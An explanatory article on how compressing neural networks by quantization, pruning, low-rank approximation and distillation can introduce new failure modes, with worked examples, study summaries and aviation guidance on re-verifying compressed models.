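# Why compressed AI models can fail in new ways, and how they are verified, monitored and restricted

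## What compression is and what safety engineers mean by a failure mode

Model compression means turning a trained machine-learning model into a smaller or faster one that does the same job. Developers train models on servers with plenty of memory and power, then have to run them on devices with less of both, such as a phone or the computer in a car. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods by researchers from German carmakers, suppliers and institutes, lists the restrictions that keep large networks out of real-time products: hardware, model size, energy use and the time each answer takes. Limited memory has also led designers of aircraft collision avoidance systems to use compression.

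A team might train a model for a reversing camera that brakes the car when a person is behind it, and record the model's results on thousands of test images. If the model is too big for the chip in the car, someone makes a smaller one from it, and the smaller one goes into production. The test report still describes the original model, so nobody knows whether its results hold for the one in the car until someone checks.

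A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, come from training. It takes an input, here an image, and passes it through a series of layers that multiply and add numbers to produce a score for each possible answer, such as 0.7 for "person" and 0.3 for "clear". The surrounding software usually picks the answer with the highest score. Inference means running the trained network on a new input. A chat model works the same way, but it scores every word fragment that could come next.

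The original model is the trained model before compression, and its weights are usually 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. The compressed model is the smaller version that replaces it. One original can have many compressed versions, because each combination of tool and settings produces its own.

### Four ways to make a model smaller

The list of compression methods has been stable for years. Houben and colleagues name quantization, pruning, low-rank factorization and knowledge distillation, and *Dynamics as Code* (2026) names the same four.

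Quantization stores each number with fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so every weight has to move to the nearest value on a coarse scale. In the widely used version, which Houben and colleagues call uniform quantization, the allowed values lie at equal distances and the tool stores a scale factor, s, alongside the weights:

code = round(weight ÷ s), and recovered weight = s × code

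Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.7 and the tool uses the 4-bit codes from −7 to 7. Then s is 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes code 2, and the device reads it back as 0.2. With 8 bits the codes run from −127 to 127, s is about 0.0055, and the same weight comes back as 0.2315. Some tools also clip the few largest weights so that the rest get a finer scale. These tools choose where to clip in different ways, which is one reason two 4-bit builds of the same original can differ.

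A chat model with 7 billion weights stored at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each needs 7 billion × 2 = 14 billion bytes of memory, which is 14 gigabytes. At 8 bits the weights take 7 gigabytes, and at 4 bits they take 3.5. On a phone with 8 gigabytes of memory, only the 4-bit version would leave reasonable room for other software. Storing one 16-bit scale factor for every 128 weights adds about 0.11 gigabytes. These figures leave out the working memory that a running model needs for its intermediate results.

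Those intermediate results, called activations, can have their own precision, so saying only that a model was quantized doesn't fully describe the build. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of compression methods for language models, uses the usual shorthand, in which W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations. This mainly saves memory. W8A8 means 8 bits for both, so a suitable chip can also do the multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, which takes less computing power.

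A developer can quantize a model after training, or simulate the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. Houben and colleagues note that the second method often gives higher accuracy, but that post-training quantization is attractive in practice because it needs no training data and its tools can be independent of the training tools. This convenience also means that the person who compresses a model may never have met the people who tested it.

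Pruning removes weights, or larger parts of the network, that seem to contribute little. Houben and colleagues recall that researchers in the 1990s proposed pruning as "a way of systematically damaging neural networks", which is still a fair description. Some methods look only at the weights and remove the parts with the smallest values. Others run training data through the network, remove one part at a time, and measure how much the training error grows.

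The savings from pruning depend on what it removes. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the network. The file shrinks only if it leaves out the zeros, and it must then record where they were. For example, a 7-billion-weight model stored at 16 bits per weight, with half its weights removed, needs 7 gigabytes for the remaining weights and nearly 0.9 more for a one-bit marker at every position. The model runs faster only on hardware that can skip the zeros. Structured pruning removes whole filters or layers, leaving an ordinary, smaller network that any chip can run faster. A semi-structured pattern called 2:4 falls between the two, with two of every four neighbouring weights set to zero.

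Low-rank approximation replaces a large table of weights, or matrix, inside the network with the product of smaller ones. *Frugal Machine Learning for Energy-efficient, and Resource-aware Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the common method, singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components, ranks them by size and keeps only the largest. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. If 256 components are enough, two matrices of 4,096 by 256 can replace it with about 2.1 million numbers, which takes an eighth of the memory and multiplications, but keeping 2,048 components would save nothing.

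Distillation trains a new, smaller model (the student) to imitate the original (the teacher). The student learns from the teacher's scores as well as its final answers. For a given image, scores of 0.7 for "person" and 0.3 for "clear" carry more information than the label "person" alone. The developer can choose almost any size for the student and saves memory and computation in proportion, but has to do another training run. A student trained from scratch shares no weights with its teacher, so any resemblance is in their outputs. For large language models, where such training is too expensive, von Rad and colleagues describe a shortcut in which the developer prunes the original, then trains what is left with the unpruned original as teacher.

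Developers also combine the methods. *Compression Trinity* (2026) treats them as complementary, and *Dynamics as Code* describes methods that correct a quantized model by adding small low-rank matrices. The order matters, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), because each step can change the range of functions the network can represent. Pruning a model and then quantizing it therefore gives a different build from doing the reverse.

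All four methods replace the original's calculation with an approximation, and so some answers can change.

### Errors, failures and hazards

Whether a changed answer matters depends on its consequences, which safety engineers describe with standard terms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. Failure modes are the different ways service can depart from correct service, and engineers rank them by severity.

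The reversing camera system's service is to brake for people. Suppose the camera takes thirty images a second and the software brakes after the model answers "person" for three images in a row. A child walks behind the car, and the model answers "clear" for one image and "person" for the next three. The "clear" is an error but doesn't cause a failure, because the car brakes only a thirtieth of a second late, still well within its requirement. If the model answers "clear" for two seconds, the car does not brake, and the system has failed. Even this failure may not injure the child, who may have stepped aside.

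The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes the same distinction in its concept paper on machine learning in aviation: errors "may cause failures, but are not considered to be failures". A list of a compressed model's wrong answers therefore overstates the danger if the rest of the system absorbs most of them. The danger can also be greater than a low rate of wrong answers suggests if they come in a row, as they might when the same child stands in the same bad light for sixty images.

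A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. In this example, the hazard is the car rolling backwards towards a person without braking or warning. Braking for a shadow is a failure mode too, but in an empty garage it is only a nuisance. Engineers start from the hazards and work back to the model outputs that could contribute to them, because the model's accuracy score counts every mistake equally.

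Avižienis and colleagues treat each component of a system as a system in its own right, so the same vocabulary applies to the model. The model's service is its answer, and a failure mode is a recognisable kind of wrong answer, such as "clear" for small children in dark coats. A new failure mode is a kind of wrong answer that the compressed model gives and the original did not. Suppose that 10,000 test images show a person and that the original and compressed models each miss 100 of them, so both score 99 per cent. Sixty of the missed images are the same for both models. The compressed model detects forty adults whom the original missed, but it misses forty children in dark coats, all of whom the original detected.

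If the specification required only 99 per cent, the compressed model did not break it. But Avižienis and colleagues say that a service can also fail because its specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. They also distinguish active faults, which are causing errors, from dormant faults, which are not. If a rounded weight counts as a fault, most such faults are dormant on most inputs, and a test finds only those that its own images activate.

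Verification checks a system or component against its requirements, which hold under stated conditions called the operating domain. EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system and "operational design domain" (ODD) for the finer detail that the machine-learning part needs, including the range and distribution of each condition. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, calls the ODD a key component of the developer's argument that the learning process was sound, since it also determines which data the developer collects. The camera's ODD might be reversing below 10 km/h with a clean lens, in daylight or street lighting. One range can depend on another, so the speed limit might drop to 5 km/h at dusk. EASA calls a situation an edge case if it is rare on one of these conditions (very low sun) and a corner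 case if it is rare on two or more (very low sun and a steep ramp).

A safety monitor is a separate component that watches inputs or outputs during use and intervenes when the model should not be trusted. In the car, it could check the brightness of the image and compare the model's answer with the ultrasonic parking sensors. It can flag a suspect answer without having the correct one. Houben and colleagues give an example from automated driving, in which a detector of unfamiliar inputs triggers a switch between a model for city streets and one for motorways.

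A fallback is whatever takes over when a monitor intervenes. The camera's fallback might be the beeping of the parking sensors, with the driver in charge of the brake. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a degraded mode, in which the system still offers part of its service. A fallback helps only if it is safe in the situation that triggered it, and a driver who has come to rely on automatic braking may be a poor fallback.

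### From training to deployment

The usual order of work has five steps.

1. The team trains the model until its weights are final.
2. It tests the trained model on images that it kept out of training, and compares the results with the requirements.
3. Someone compresses the model.
4. Someone converts it for the device. EASA describes this as removing the parts that only training needs and rewriting the file in a format that the target platform accepts. Engineers then build the result into the device's software or hardware.
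5. The manufacturer deploys it.

EASA's concept paper puts conversion before optimisation, its word for changes that fit a model to the device's resources. In both sequences, the test in step 2 comes before the model changes. In EASA's terms, the trained model is what exists at the end of training, and the inference model is what exists after every transformation for the target platform. EASA asks for a check on each in its guidance. EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint project with the company Daedalean, draws the process as a W. The classical engineering diagram is a V, which runs down through requirements and design and back up through verification. The W adds a rise in the middle, where the team verifies the trained model, before the final rise, where it verifies the inference model.

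A developer who stops after the middle rise has evidence about a model that no customer will use. The model changes at step 3, when weights are rounded or removed, and its outputs can change further at step 4, where the device's mathematical libraries may compute slightly different results from the same weights. Under the concept paper, the developer should identify every transformation after training, state beforehand how far the new outputs may differ from the old, and run the inference model on the test data again. The developer should also test it with disturbed inputs, such as sensor noise, and in adverse conditions such as snow and fog. Repeating only the accuracy test on the compressed camera model would have given a score of 99 per cent.

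The concept paper is non-binding guidance. EASA has since moved towards formal requirements. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment, which sets out detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, went out for public comment on 10 November 2025, according to a notice from the Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025).

In aviation, at least one applicant is responsible for the whole chain. With a chat model whose weights are public, one organisation may train and test the 16-bit original, an unrelated party may publish a 4-bit build, and a third party may put that build into a product. The third party then has safety results for the original but not for the build, and unless it runs the tests itself, nobody has tested the model its customers use.

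## How compression creates errors the original model did not make

Compression shifts a model's scores slightly on almost every input, but most answers stay the same. An answer changes only when the scores move relative to each other by more than the gap between the top two. Rounding is the easiest case to follow because its error has an exact limit.

### From rounded weights to a reversed decision

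Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of the scale factor s, which is therefore also the step between neighbouring values. If the tool does not clip any weights,

s = largest absolute weight ÷ largest code

The nearest multiple is never more than half a step away, so the error in any one weight is at most s ÷ 2. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) derives this limit for rounding to whole numbers, where the error lies between −½ and ½. The derivation also shows that rounding is most sensitive at thresholds such as 2.5, where the rounded value jumps from 2 to 3. Two almost equal weights can therefore end up a whole step apart.

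Suppose the last part of the reversing camera's network multiplies four inputs by four weights and adds the results. A positive sum means "person" and a negative one means "clear". The weights are 0.80, −0.29, −0.29 and −0.18, and for one image all four inputs are 1. The sum is +0.04, so the original model outputs "person".

With signed 4-bit codes from −7 to 7, the step is 0.80 ÷ 7 = 0.114. The recovered weights, to three decimals, are these:

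| Original weight | Code | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7 | 0.800 | 0.000 |
| −0.29 | −3 | −0.343 | −0.053 |
| −0.29 | −3 | −0.343 | −0.053 |
| −0.18 | −2 | −0.229 | −0.049 |
| **Sum: +0.04** | **−1** | **−0.114** | **−0.154** |

Each error is smaller than half a step (0.057), but all three lower the sum, taking it from +0.04 to −0.114, and the car no longer brakes for this image. With 8-bit codes from −127 to 127, the step is 0.0063 and the sum stays near +0.038. Rounding to 8 bits cannot reverse the decision here, because four errors of at most 0.0031 add up to less than 0.013.

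For any such sum, the total error is at most half a step times the sum of the absolute inputs. Larger inputs magnify the error, and more error can accumulate when there are more inputs. *MCEL* (2026), which studies disturbances to weights after quantization, also finds that the error grows in proportion to the step and accumulates within a neuron, the unit that computes the sum.

In a large layer, however, most errors cancel. With 4,096 inputs of 1 and a step s of 0.1, the sum would be off by about 205 if every error were as large as possible and had the same sign. If the errors are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere within half a step, the typical error is s × √(4,096 ÷ 12), or about 1.8. This is one reason mild quantization often changes little. Another is that the 8-bit step is eighteen times finer than the 4-bit one.

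Small differences in training can change which inputs fail. If the two middle weights had been −0.285 instead of −0.29, they would have rounded to code −2, and the 4-bit sum would have been +0.114. Compressing two nearly identical models can therefore produce builds that disagree.

The largest weight sets the step for all the others, which is why, as Houben and colleagues note, outliers cause poor precision. Clipping reduces the error on ordinary weights but creates a large error on the outliers. If the tool clips the 0.80 to 0.70, the step becomes 0.1 and the three negative weights land within 0.02 of their original values. But the clipped weight is now 0.10 too low, the sum is −0.10, and the answer is still wrong.

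### Decision margins

When a model chooses among several answers, its decision margin is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the runner-up. If compression can change each score by at most e, it can change the model's answer only when the margin is 2e or less, because in the worst case the top score falls by e while the runner-up rises by e. If e is 0.1, compression could change the answer for an image that scores 0.55 for "person" and 0.45 for "clear", but not for one that scores 0.7 and 0.3. A chat model's refusal may also score only slightly higher than a compliant answer.

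For a network with many layers, a guaranteed value of e is hard to calculate and often too large to be useful, so researchers also measure margins directly. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) measured them in an encoder, a network that reads a text and picks one of several options in a single pass, before and after rounding its weights to between 8 and 3 bits. It expressed each margin as the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities. The margin after rounding was roughly the original margin plus a constant, which was −0.02 at 8 bits and −1.23 at 3 bits. This rule accounted for nearly all the variation between items at 8 bits but only 39 per cent at 3 bits, where an item's original margin no longer predicted well what would happen to it.

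*Sirius-Tiamat* also removed whole layers. Without its top eight layers, the encoder's margins shrank to about a ninth of their former size, but only 2.4 per cent of its answers changed. Those were mostly close calls. When an item whose answer changed was paired at random with one whose answer didn't, the changed item had the smaller original margin 91 per cent of the time. A tester can therefore find many of the likely disagreements in advance by sorting inputs by the original model's margin, at least for a model that behaves like this one. The test items were synthetic, and real inputs may include more close calls.

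Some inputs have small margins by design. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) studies advice on how a person could reverse an automated decision. A lender might tell a rejected applicant that paying off 2,000 euros of debt would secure the loan. Advice that asks for the smallest sufficient change takes the applicant only just past the model's threshold. If the lender later quantizes the model, the applicant may pay off the debt and still be rejected. An ordinary accuracy test can miss this error because it includes applicants only as they were before following the advice. The paper proposes a quantization method that protects these margins, and it reports fewer broken recommendations at comparable accuracy.

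### How the other three methods fail

Pruning has no half-step limit, because removing a weight changes the sum by the whole weight times its input. In the four-weight example, removing the smaller half of the weights takes out −0.18 and one −0.29 and leaves a sum of +0.51. The answer is still "person", but a close call now looks clear. In other cases, pruning removes the weights that kept the answer right.

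Developers usually retrain after pruning to repair such damage. Retraining reduces the average error on the training data, and common cases dominate that average. Removing a weight that matters for only a few images raises the average very little, so many rules for choosing weights may remove it, and retraining may do little to repair the loss. Pruning can therefore leave a model unable to recognize a rare class. It can also leave one small layer with too few weights to pass on its input, a failure that the intrusion-detector study described below traced in detail.

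Low-rank approximation drops the directions in which a matrix amplifies its input least, regardless of how much harm losing them could do. The output changes by at most the largest dropped amplification factor times the length of the input, but that can still exceed the margin. Suppose a layer passes on two numbers, 5u and 0.2v, and the next layer adds them and answers "person" if the sum is positive and "clear" if it is negative. u measures how much a shape resembles a standing adult, and v how much it resembles a crouching child. The approximation keeps 5u and drops 0.2v. This doesn't change the answer for most images, because u decides it. But an image with u = −0.02 and v = 1 scores −0.1 + 0.2 = +0.1 with the original model and −0.1 with the compressed one, so the answer changes from "person" to "clear".

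A distilled student learns to match its teacher only on the kinds of input in its training data. For example, the teacher may have learned from a million images, 50,000 of them taken at night, while the developer distils it using 200,000 daytime images. The student could then agree with the teacher on every daytime image but give arbitrary answers on night images, because no training example corrected its scores on them. It also learns the teacher's mistakes on the images used to train it. These accounts of low-rank approximation and distillation follow from how the methods work, and they indicate where to look for errors but not how often they occur.

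### Why a good average can hide a bad loss

Overall accuracy weights each group of inputs by its share of the test set:

change in overall accuracy = sum over all groups of (share × change in the group's accuracy)

A driver-assistance system that reads speed-limit signs might be tested on 10,000 signs, 100 of which are temporary signs at roadworks. The original model correctly reads 96 per cent of each kind, or 9,504 ordinary signs and 96 temporary ones. The compressed model correctly reads 9,520 ordinary signs but only 40 temporary ones. Its overall accuracy is 95.6 per cent, a drop of 0.4 points that many teams would accept. But it misses 60 of the 100 temporary signs, up from 4, and the small gain on ordinary signs hides part of that loss in the overall figure.

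Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) made this problem widely known with *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*. They used three image collections, the largest being ImageNet, with 1,000 classes. For every compression setting, they trained 30 networks independently to separate the effect of compression from chance differences between training runs. They applied pruning gradually during training and quantization after training. For each class, they tested whether its accuracy had changed by a different amount than the overall accuracy. They also counted the images for which the compressed networks' most common answer differed from that of the uncompressed networks.

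| ImageNet network | Overall accuracy (%) | Classes with a significant relative change | Images with a changed usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68 | – | – |
| 16-bit | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |
| 30% pruned | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |

Removing half the weights lowered accuracy by less than one point overall but shifted accuracy on 170 classes relative to the average. Some of these classes gained, but the average loss was far larger than the average gain. The low counts need some caution because Hooker and colleagues used a 5 per cent significance threshold, which would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance even if compression did nothing. The 58 classes for 16-bit storage are hardly more than that. Storing weights in 16 bits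 barely alters them, so the 2,019 changed images in that row probably also reflect ordinary variation between training runs.

Hooker and colleagues' results support the claim that 8-bit quantization is much milder than pruning 90 per cent of the weights. From that comparison they conclude more broadly that quantization does less uneven damage than pruning, but at equal overall accuracy they found more shifted classes in the 8-bit fixed-point networks (119) than in the 30 per cent pruned ones (68).

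The images whose answers changed were difficult. Uncompressed networks got about 40 per cent of them right, against 77 per cent for the whole test set. In a study with 85 participants, 44 per cent of these images required a fine distinction, such as between two species of crab, compared with 9 per cent of the others. A fifth of the images with changed answers had a wrong or inadequate label. Some of the changes therefore reflect a problem with the label and not a new error, and a person has to look at the images to tell which.

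*Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) supports the finding for rare classes in medicine. The researchers pruned two kinds of image network for chest X-rays and skin lesions by up to 95 per cent, using four methods and repeating each run three times. In the X-ray training set, the most common label had 44,625 images and the rarest, air trapped in the middle of the chest, had 88. Under all four methods, the rarer classes generally lost accuracy earlier and lost more of it.

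Two of the four methods trained the network after choosing which weights to remove, while the other two pruned a finished model without retraining it. The pattern appeared in both pairs, so a lack of retraining cannot fully explain it. Training did seem to reduce the decline, since SNIP, the method with the smallest decline, was one of the two that included it. But the pairs also differ in how they choose weights, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Khalid and colleagues recommend moderate pruning as a practical balance.

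Researchers also checked the heat maps that show a doctor which parts of an image influenced the network's answer. A pruned network can keep an acceptable average score while its heat map highlights a different part of the image, which makes the map useless for catching a wrong answer.

Compressing a language model can affect different groups in opposite ways that cancel out in the average. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) measured how often models prefer a stereotyped answer. After one 3-bit quantization, this preference rose by about 6 percentage points for the male group and fell by about 4 for the female group, while the overall figure hardly moved. If a test set contains too few examples of a group, however, it cannot show whether compression made the model worse for that group. In another test, the preference rose by 37.5 points for questions about Down's syndrome, but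 the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −17.3 to +74.4, so there may have been no real change.

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) also found hidden damage inside language models. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many separate features, to count the features that did not survive compression. It compared 6-bit rounding with pruning, adjusted so that both gave about the same perplexity, the usual average measure of how well a model predicts text. In Gemma-2-2B, 49 per cent of the features did not survive rounding and 61 per cent did not survive pruning, so the two compressed models were not equivalent despite their similar perplexity. The two methods damaged largely the same features. A damaged feature does not always lead to a wrong answer.

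### Bad weather, noise and misplaced confidence

A compressed model may also do well on clean test images but badly on the noisy or blurred ones that a real camera produces. Hooker and colleagues tested their pruned ImageNet networks on images with artificial noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. With 90 per cent of the weights removed, accuracy fell relative to the original network by 40 per cent on one kind of noise, 8 per cent on images with altered brightness and about 5 per cent on clean images. A single robustness score would have averaged out the differences between types of corruption.

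Compression can also change a model's confidence, even when its answer stays the same. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence. Houben and colleagues note that neural networks tend to be overconfident, especially on unfamiliar inputs. Calibration matters for safety because a system may use the model's confidence to decide when to brake early, ask a person or switch to a fallback.

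The usual measure is the expected calibration error. A tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and calculates

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. On 800 of them, its average confidence is 0.95 and its accuracy is 0.93. On the other 200, its average confidence is 0.75 and its accuracy is 0.50. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.066. Most of it comes from the 200 answers, half of which are wrong despite the model's fairly high confidence.

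The margins in *Sirius-Tiamat* illustrate how compression can change a model's confidence. With two options, a margin of 4 on the paper's logarithmic scale means 98 per cent confidence. After eight layers are removed, the paper's fitted rule (0.11 times the old margin, minus 0.18) gives a margin of 0.26, or 56 per cent confidence. The answer is the same, but a system that refers cases to a person whenever confidence is below 80 per cent would now refer almost all of them. Pruning can also raise confidence, as in the four-weight example, and the system would then refer too few.

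The most encouraging evidence on both problems comes from Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024), in *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*. They removed up to 70 per cent of individual weights, filters or channels (larger groups of weights) from trained image networks of several designs, then retrained each network for 40 epochs, or passes through the training data. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and a version of it with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity.

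Removing individual weights lowered the calibration error at every level of pruning tested. Removing filters or channels left the error similar or lower up to 40 or 50 per cent removal, and not much higher beyond that. Accuracy on corrupted images was similar to or better than the original model's in all cases but one. The exception was a network that began to lose accuracy when about 60 per cent of its channels were gone.

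Differences between the experiments could explain why these results seem to contradict those of Hooker and colleagues. CIFAR-10 is a much easier task than ImageNet, and Hooker and colleagues found only one or two of CIFAR-10's ten classes significantly affected. They also pruned up to 90 per cent, where damage was greatest. Some of the pruning by Mitra and colleagues was milder than the percentages suggest, because they removed filters from only some layers. They also averaged over all classes and types of corruption, so a loss in one class under one kind of noise would be hard to see.

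The improvement may also come partly from the retraining rather than the missing weights. The pruned networks had 40 epochs of training that the original did not, and Mitra and colleagues do not describe giving the original the same extra training as a control. This makes little practical difference to a developer who always retrains after pruning, but the good results may not carry over to a model that someone prunes and ships without retraining.

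The pruned networks in this study compared well with the originals but were still not safe in bad conditions. Accuracy dropped from over 90 per cent on clean images to under 55 per cent at the worst level of corruption, with or without pruning.

### A starved layer in an intrusion detector

Most of the studies above record which classes compression harms but do not establish why. Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, traced a severe loss to a specific cause and repaired it. The model was an intrusion detector, which labels attacks in network traffic. It had to distinguish 34 types of traffic, 33 of them attacks, in a public dataset of 3.7 million records.

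The detector is a small convolutional network, which slides filters along the list of traffic measurements. Its first layer has 64 filters with three weights each, or 192 weights. Biswas removed the smallest 80 per cent of the weights in every layer, a common method, and retrained the network for eight epochs. Only 38 weights remained in the first layer. The probability that a filter keeps at least one of its three weights is about 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49, so roughly half the filters no longer received any input. Biswas calls this input-layer starvation.

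Overall accuracy fell from 71 to 55 per cent. The loss was greater when every class counted equally, with macro-F1, the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, halving from 0.542 to 0.271. A class's F1 score combines the share of that class that the detector finds with the share of its alerts for that class that are right. Biswas counted 17 of the 34 classes as damaged, meaning that the share found fell by at least 10 points, and by clearly more than chance, in at least three of five independently trained models.

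The pruned detector gave attacks the wrong names and raised far more false alarms, but it did not let more attacks through. When scored only on whether it could tell attacks from other traffic, it did slightly better than the original, 0.972 against 0.969, so a team that checked only this score would have seen an improvement. These two scores appear to come from a single model.

The small number of weights left after 80 per cent pruning does not by itself explain the detector's collapse. Biswas pruned two other types of network until they had fewer weights left than the damaged detector's 5,823. One of them, a perceptron (a plain network in which every input connects to every unit of the first layer), kept 5,145 weights and lost only 0.013 of macro-F1, with no damaged classes.

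Biswas then varied how many weights the first layer kept, while leaving the rest of the detector 80 per cent pruned. With 154 of the layer's 192 weights, the loss was 0.014. With 96 it was 0.055, with 38 it was 0.271, and with 10 the detector was practically useless. This steady increase is good evidence that pruning the first layer caused the damage, and the reverse experiment strengthened it. When Biswas cut the input layer of the robust perceptron to 38 weights, the perceptron collapsed too, with damage to 18 classes.

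The arrangement of the remaining weights also mattered. The detector lost 0.018 with 96 weights spread over all 64 filters, but 0.212 with the same number packed into 32 filters. The number of filters that still receive input is therefore more informative than the number of weights left in a layer.

Two changes to the recipe prevented the collapse. One left the first layer unpruned, which kept only 154 more weights. The other used a single size threshold for the whole network, which kept more of the first layer's relatively large weights. Biswas also found a way to repair detectors that had already collapsed.

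| Version of the detector | Weights in first layer | Macro-F1 | Damaged classes | Harmless traffic flagged as attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 192 | 0.542 | – | 28.6% |
| 80% removed from every layer | 38 | 0.271 | 17 | 56.3% |
| First layer left whole | 192 | 0.529 | 2 | 30.8% |
| One threshold for the whole network | 136 | 0.527 | 0 | 34.0% |
| 80% removed from every layer, then repaired | 38 | 0.502 | 1 | 33.3% |

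Between its layers, the network subtracts a stored average from each channel of numbers and divides by a stored measure of spread. After pruning and retraining, a few of the stored averages in the first layer were wrong, which distorted everything computed after them. Biswas corrected the averages without changing any weights, by running about 800,000 unlabelled training records through the network and storing fresh ones. This recovered 85 per cent of the lost macro-F1, and the worst of the five models went from 0.009 to 0.519. Most of the information needed to tell the attacks apart had survived pruning, but the detector had not been using it. It is still unclear why retraining left those averages wrong.

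This result limits how far the older findings apply. Large image networks have thousands of weights in their first layer, and Biswas notes that the standard pruning software for them leaves that layer whole. The losses that Hooker and colleagues measured therefore need another explanation. In the intrusion detector, protecting the first layer removed about 95 per cent of the damage. The remaining damage affected two types of flood attack that are hard to distinguish from similar ones. A developer who finds that accuracy has collapsed on some classes should check for a fault in the compression procedure before accepting the loss as a consequence of making the model smaller.

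*An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025) proposes a more general precaution, which is to monitor accuracy during pruning and change the speed and order of removal when it drops. In VGG16, an image network, this delayed the collapse in accuracy on the worst class compared with existing methods. Ordinary pruning by weight size eventually reduced accuracy on every class to nearly zero, apparently because signals no longer reached the output.

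Milder compression, either storing the weights in 16 bits or quantizing part of the network to 8 bits, left the intrusion detector's macro-F1 at 0.545 or 0.546, the same as before. Biswas did not test 4-bit weights or the removal of whole filters.

The study is a preprint by a single author, and its main detector was weak even before compression, flagging 29 per cent of harmless traffic. Biswas set pass criteria before running the experiments and reports that the results missed 34 of the 72 that received a verdict. One failed prediction was that the number of surviving weights would determine the point of collapse regardless of layer width. On a second, much smaller dataset, the same recipe caused a similar collapse, but protecting the first layer prevented only about 75 per cent of it, and recomputing the averages recovered only 38 per cent of the loss. A team that recomputes the averages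 therefore still has to measure every class afterwards.

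## Deciding what must be verified again after compression

A team with a compressed model must decide which of the original model's test results still count. That depends on whether the team wants to show that the compressed model gives exactly the same outputs as the original, that its outputs stay within a stated tolerance of the original's, or that it meets the system's safety requirements regardless of what the original did.

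### Copying the original or meeting the requirements

The team can reuse the most evidence when the compressed model reproduces the original exactly. If both models give the same output for every input, they also have the same accuracy, calibration and behaviour in fog, so only properties that depend on the device, such as speed and memory use, need new tests. But few kinds of compression achieve this. Deleting a neuron whose output is always zero changes no answers, but rounding 32-bit weights to 8 bits shifts the scores on almost every input.

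Identical outputs are hard to get even without compression. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, distinguish four levels of detail at which a developer can specify a model before moving it to an aircraft's computer. Each level in this table includes everything in the levels above it.

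| Level | What the developer specifies | What can still change the output |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical formulas | The number format |
| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a result is too large for it | The order of operations |
| SL2 | The order of every operation, and how to approximate functions such as exponentials | How the chip and compiler carry out each operation |
| SL3 | The registers, arithmetic units and rounding rule | Nothing: the outputs match bit for bit |

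The order of operations matters because computers round after each step. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A developer could work out every such detail of the training software and reproduce it on the target computer. Valot and colleagues consider this very costly, and the result would match only one version of the training software, which changes regularly.

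Exact reproduction is more useful after compression. A team can quantize the camera model first, verify the quantized version thoroughly on a workstation, and then require the car's chip to reproduce that version bit for bit. Whole-number arithmetic helps because adding whole numbers in any order gives the same sum, as long as no intermediate result is too large. The workstation and the chip must still round in the same way between layers.

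A tolerance is more realistic than exact reproduction for comparing the compressed model with the original, but both treat the original as the standard. If the original misses children in dark coats, a perfect copy misses them too, and comparing their outputs doesn't reveal the error. The image networks that Mitra and colleagues tested did badly on heavily corrupted images even before pruning, so a faithful copy would too. The comparison can also be misleading when the compressed model detects a child the original missed, because the outputs disagree even though the car is safer.

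Testing the compressed model directly against the safety requirements avoids this problem. The team can reuse the hazard analysis, the definition of the operating domain, the labelled images and the test software, but it has to run the tests again. This approach misses whatever the requirements leave out. In the earlier example, both camera models met the 99 per cent requirement, and only comparing them would have drawn attention to the forty children whom the original model detected and the compressed one missed. A team can therefore use the requirements to decide whether to accept a build, and the comparison to find changes that a person should review.

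### How far the compressed model may deviate

The usual way to choose a tolerance is to pick a small number that feels safe. Valot and colleagues derive it from the requirements instead. For each measure of error, the designer sets a limit. The original's own error uses up part of that limit, and the new version may use only what remains. For the largest error on any test input, the rule is

allowed deviation = limit − original's largest error

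This works because the new version's error on an input is at most the original's error plus the difference between the two models.

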